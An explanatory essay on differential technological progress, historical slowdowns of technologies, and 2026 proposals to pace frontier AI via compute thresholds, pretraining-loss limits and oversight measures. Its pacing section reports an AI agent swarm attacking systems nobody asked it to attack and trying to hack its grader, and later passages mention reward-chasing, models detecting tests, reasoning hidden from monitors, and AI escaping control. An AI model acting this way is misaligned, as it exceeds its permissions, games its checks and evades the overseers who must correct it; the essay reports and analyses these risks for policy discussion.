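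Indirect effects are harder to foresee. For example, MIRI's warnings about AI probably hastened its development. A technology that seems dangerous can also be necessary for defence, as AI may be for designing vaccines quickly, so holding it back would delay the defence too. Ord argues that if advancing all progress were bad but advancing some parts were good, advancing the rest would be even worse. If the good parts are mostly moral and institutional, the case for differential progress could become a case for slowing much of science.

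### Will competitors go along with it?

The accelerating half of the proposal needs little cooperation. A country that cleans its indoor air protects its own people even if its rivals do nothing, and the rivals benefit too because fewer infected travellers arrive. Holding back a dangerous technology requires cooperation, because each country would like the others to stop while it continues. Buterin cites the success so far of nuclear non-proliferation as evidence that restraint can work, but he doubts it can work forever and thinks the world is becoming less cooperative.

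Builders might not cooperate either. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post, argues that the plan depends on people choosing to build only defensive technology, and on a culture that still rewards them for it in 2200. Few engineering movements have lasted that long, though religions have.

Buterin's best answer is to change the incentives through legal liability. He would make users of AI liable for the damage it does, and to some extent the companies that develop and deploy it. He also suggests holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would be liable for part of the damage. That gives the laboratory a reason to secure its machines now, whatever its owners think of d/acc. Buterin admits that liability wouldn't deter an army, and he considers armies the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.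 Courts also couldn't collect damages after human extinction, so the rule works only if smaller accidents come first.

The objection he found most compelling came from critics who expect superintelligence within a few years. They told him there wouldn't be enough time to build all these defences, so people would have to slow the danger too. Past successes don't resolve this objection. The ozone layer, which he cited in the 2023 essay, is recovering because governments agreed to act, but they had years to observe the damage first, and an error with superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it.

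In 2025 he therefore accepted that d/acc might need to slow AI temporarily, using controls built into industrial chips, if liability proved too weak. He sees both measures as stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Fitting lamps in most of a country's schools, offices and restaurants could easily take longer than that, so a delay would help most if factories were already making the lamps.

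## Technologies that were slowed, and proposals to pace AI

Buterin's fallback of slowing AI while people build defences makes sense only if somebody can slow it. Supporters of the inevitability thesis say nobody can, because they believe a technology will arrive, or progress will continue at a certain rate, whatever people decide.

The best argument for the thesis is Vinge's argument from competition, that anyone who gives up a valuable technology merely leaves it to a rival. It is strongest when there are many rivals and none can stop all the others. If twenty governments and companies agree not to build something, and each independently has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement in any year, the chance that at least one breaks it within a year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

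With four possible builders and a 2% chance each, the figure falls to 8%. The argument therefore depends on the number of competitors and how tempted they are, both of which governments can affect.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease", people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if funders neglect a line of research, general progress in tools and understanding will one day make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if a technology is physically possible but too hard to develop however long people try, or if it is within reach but nobody ever develops it.

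The conjecture contains no dates. Bostrom accepts that funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all. He also points out that people who have a capability needn't use it. Someone can accept the conjecture and still think governments could delay superintelligence by thirty years.

### "Will happen" and "is likely"

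Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". They distinguish strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, who say that it will happen, from weak ones, who say that it is likely. Both positions depend on three assumptions: that intelligence doesn't have to be biological, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The strong position requires certainty about all three. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 73%.

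Fisher and Severini also suspect that weak transformationalists get some of their confidence from strong ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom based his predicted dates on surveys of experts. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and in the more recent survey only 31% of those asked replied. People who already took the singularity seriously were probably more likely to answer.

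Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling, as Moore's law partly was. A small example with invented payoffs shows how this can work for a developer with one rival.

| The developer's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
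| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 3 |

Each company would prefer that both hold back. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will race, holding back is worth 7 on average and racing 6.5, so it holds back. At 50%, holding back is worth 5 and racing 5.5, so it races. The two options are worth the same at 40%. A speech that persuades both companies that a race is certain will therefore start one, and the prediction will appear correct because the speech caused the race.

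If winning alone is worth 12 instead of 8, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and reassurance achieves nothing without outside enforcement. Much of the argument over pacing AI depends on which of these two games the companies are playing.

### Four technologies that people slowed

| Technology | Who slowed it, and how | For how long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists put off some experiments voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975, followed by strict laboratory rules | Delayed research |
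| Supersonic flight over the United States | The aviation regulator banned it for civil aircraft | From 1973; the president ordered a repeal in June 2025 | Longer journeys and little work on quieter aircraft |
| Editing human embryos to make babies | National laws, funding bans and professional disapproval | Since about 2015, with one known breach by the end of 2025 | Possible treatments for a few families |
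| Nuclear power in the United States | Regulators, protesters, courts and utilities worried about cost | No new reactor construction from the late 1970s to 2013 | More coal smoke and carbon dioxide |

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different sources, often different species. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with it. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the moratorium.

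The rules that followed the pause probably delayed research more than the pause itself. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team had to go to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a secure enough laboratory for its attempt to make human insulin in bacteria. The start-up Genentech assembled the insulin gene chemically, which the rules didn't cover, and succeeded first.

The American ban on supersonic flight over land limited speed, although people's objection was to sonic booms. Even a quiet supersonic airliner couldn't fly at full speed from New York to Los Angeles, so manufacturers had little reason to design one. The ban wasn't the only obstacle, since Concorde also burned a lot of fuel and only two airlines bought it.

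The ban on editing embryos held after a scientist broke it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered to resist HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and in 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none that explicitly allowed them. This response counts against the inevitability thesis, under which other clinics should have hurried to catch up. The restraint may not last, since by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing.

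Nobody planned the slowdown in nuclear power. Costs were already rising when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public and brought stricter rules, and American utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 planned reactors. France kept building and eventually got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, so neither the technology nor the market forced the American outcome. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's later decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal.

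All four technologies still exist, so none of these cases refutes Bostrom's conjecture. They do refute the claim that nobody can change the pace of development, since people slowed it with measures ranging from a seven-month pause to a half-century ban. But these cases were chosen because people had slowed the technology, and other attempts have failed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its full extent only when scientists defected.

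### Is AI different?

Defenders of the thesis reply that AI is more valuable than any of these technologies, easier to copy and harder to monitor. The first point is hard to dispute. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of the world's yearly output, and far more than supersonic airliners ever offered.

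Copying is a smaller obstacle to slowing AI than it seems. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who steals or downloads it can run it on suitable machines, so governments will find it very hard to recall a model that has spread. But copying the best model doesn't produce a better one. Slowing the development of the most advanced systems requires cooperation from the few companies that can build them, at least at first. Some of their followers would slow down too, because they would have less to copy.

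The most serious difference is that a ban on AI training runs would be harder to monitor than a ban on supersonic flight. Everyone under the flight path hears a sonic boom, but a prohibited training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. Inspectors can look for the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, and for the best chips, which very few factories can make. How much that helps depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs.

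A single breach could also do more harm with AI than with human embryo editing. He Jiankui's experiment harmed few people, and other countries could keep their bans afterwards. If one laboratory built a superintelligence that escaped control, the restraint of all the others would not protect anyone.

### Government action in 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that took Anthropic's two best models off the market, and the company restored them on 1 July. A presidential order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government has created one in practice. OpenAI limited the first release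 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a company must do to pass.

These measures show that a government can stop the sale of a leading AI model within days, but stopping sales doesn't necessarily stop development. A company that can't sell a model can still use it in its own laboratory, where it may speed up work on the next one.

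In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what they call "super intelligence". It commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

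On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the ruling would bind only the companies in the case.

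Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan does not limit the pace of AI development, but enforcing such a limit would require disclosure and independent checks.

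### The case for pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance, without necessarily stopping them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the word common with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The second was that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

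He thinks the pause many researchers requested in 2023 made little sense, because they could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two of research on existing models could now greatly reduce the danger. The moratorium on recombinant DNA supports his reasoning. The biologists had the specific task of working out how to do the experiments safely, and they ended their pause when they had a plan.

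Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It has also delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger, so Anthropic's delay matters mainly if other companies respond to it.

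In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also pace the leading models and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible could also support pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, offers the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a saying popular among soldiers. A simple model makes the idea more precise. Let v be the speed of progress in normal times, h the yearly chance of an accident bad enough to make governments freeze the technology, and F the length of the freeze in years. In the long run

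average speed = v / (1 + hF)

| Policy | Normal speed | Yearly chance of a freeze | Average speed with ten-year freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.0 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Slower and much safer | 0.8 | 2% | 0.67 |
| Slower and slightly safer | 0.8 | 8% | 0.44 |

Going more slowly gets people further in the second row but not in the third. The accelerationist case for pacing therefore holds only if companies use the extra time well and the public reacts to an accident roughly as Americans reacted to Three Mile Island. The case also leaves out accidents that nobody survives, and including them would strengthen it.

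### Why a limit on computing leaks

Pacing AI requires a quantity to limit. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the computing used to train a model, because companies can count it and large amounts require expensive chips. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

However, better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach any given capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years.

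| Years from now | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

In the last column, a developer could repeat today's training run after three years with less than half a per cent of the computing it needs now. Anthropic has been asking since June for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. That would restore the threshold's original reach for about two years at the slower rate or 15 months at the faster one, after which lawmakers would have to lower it again.

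Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable models at the time. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan expects that a company could stay among the leaders without exceeding that figure in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, worried that this ruins most proposals for international agreements, because inspectors who watch only the big clusters would miss dangerous training runs elsewhere. Another participant thought a secret project would now be easier, so that a pause couldn't last as long. A third replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, which leaves room for its very best ones to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair reading, but it only postpones the problem by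 a year or two.

Limiting a company's total stock of chips would work better than limiting each training run, since Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But if r, the return to software research, is above 1, progress can speed up even with a fixed stock of chips.

### Limiting how well a model predicts

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested a different quantity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. The loss is

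loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

Pachocki proposes common limits that developers promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own computer code, but he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

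That limit could be close. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range in two and a half months and leave it after four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, entering the range would have taken about a year and a half. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also admits that its test contains little data.

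Loss is a better target than computing power because it reflects algorithmic progress. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that using it as a limit has three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. OpenAI's older models illustrate this. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and the last column is based on a hypothetical promise by developers not to go below a loss of 0.89.

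| Model | Loss | Capability score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should without harming the final product, for example by changing how they finish pretraining. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model do badly on tests of finished work is harder, because a company must either sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors might notice.

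His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, much as the DNA rules pushed Genentech towards chemical synthesis. Genentech's route was harmless, but Kaplan thinks this one could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. In the company's automated tests, its most heavily pretrained recent model misbehaved least. He concedes this evidence is preliminary, since that model was also the best at recognising when it was being tested. More capable pretrained models may also do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it, which is Pachocki's main worry.

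Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 780, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.78 and the one that splits it into 1,500 scores 0.52. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a shared test passage that none of them had trained on.

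Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. He also supports a waiting period, in which a company keeps each new model out of AI research for some days while evaluators examine it. If a laboratory finishes a new model every seven weeks, a ten-day wait would keep the latest one out of research for about a fifth of the time. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so they would lose less than a fifth of their progress.

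Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of research and the quality of human oversight deserve at least as much attention as capability. These measures are closer to what people fear, though a company can dispute them more easily than it can dispute a single number.

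### Opponents of pacing

Some opponents of the proposal to pace AI distrust the people making it. Karpf agrees that AI needs slowing and that nothing about its future is inevitable, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Amodei called for everyone to slow down when his own company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves the current gaps between companies benefits the leader.

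Marc Andreessen made a harsher version of this complaint in 2023, in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote. He described some of those who warn about AI as chief executives who would profit from a government-approved "cartel" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. The word has some basis, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may well break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination need government help for legal reasons. Both objections are good reasons for legislators to set the limits and for outsiders to check them, but neither shows that pacing is a bad idea.

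Another objection is that the danger would build up during the delay. Lorica reports Anthropic's own warning that laboratories could spend the time finding better ways to train models. If efficiency rises sixfold during a year without large training runs, the first run afterward will achieve what would have taken six times as much computing a year earlier. Progress would arrive in one jump, which is harder to prepare for than steady growth. Pacing avoids this only if it also covers research, which is much harder for inspectors to observe than training.

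Opponents who fear China focus most on the third of Amodei's steps. He shares their fear of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, and wants to keep restricting the sale of advanced chips to China while negotiating with it on safety. The size of the American lead then limits how long American companies can delay. If Chinese companies are six months behind and keep working, American companies can delay for at most six months before they lose their lead, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. A longer delay requires Chinese agreement and a way to verify it. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
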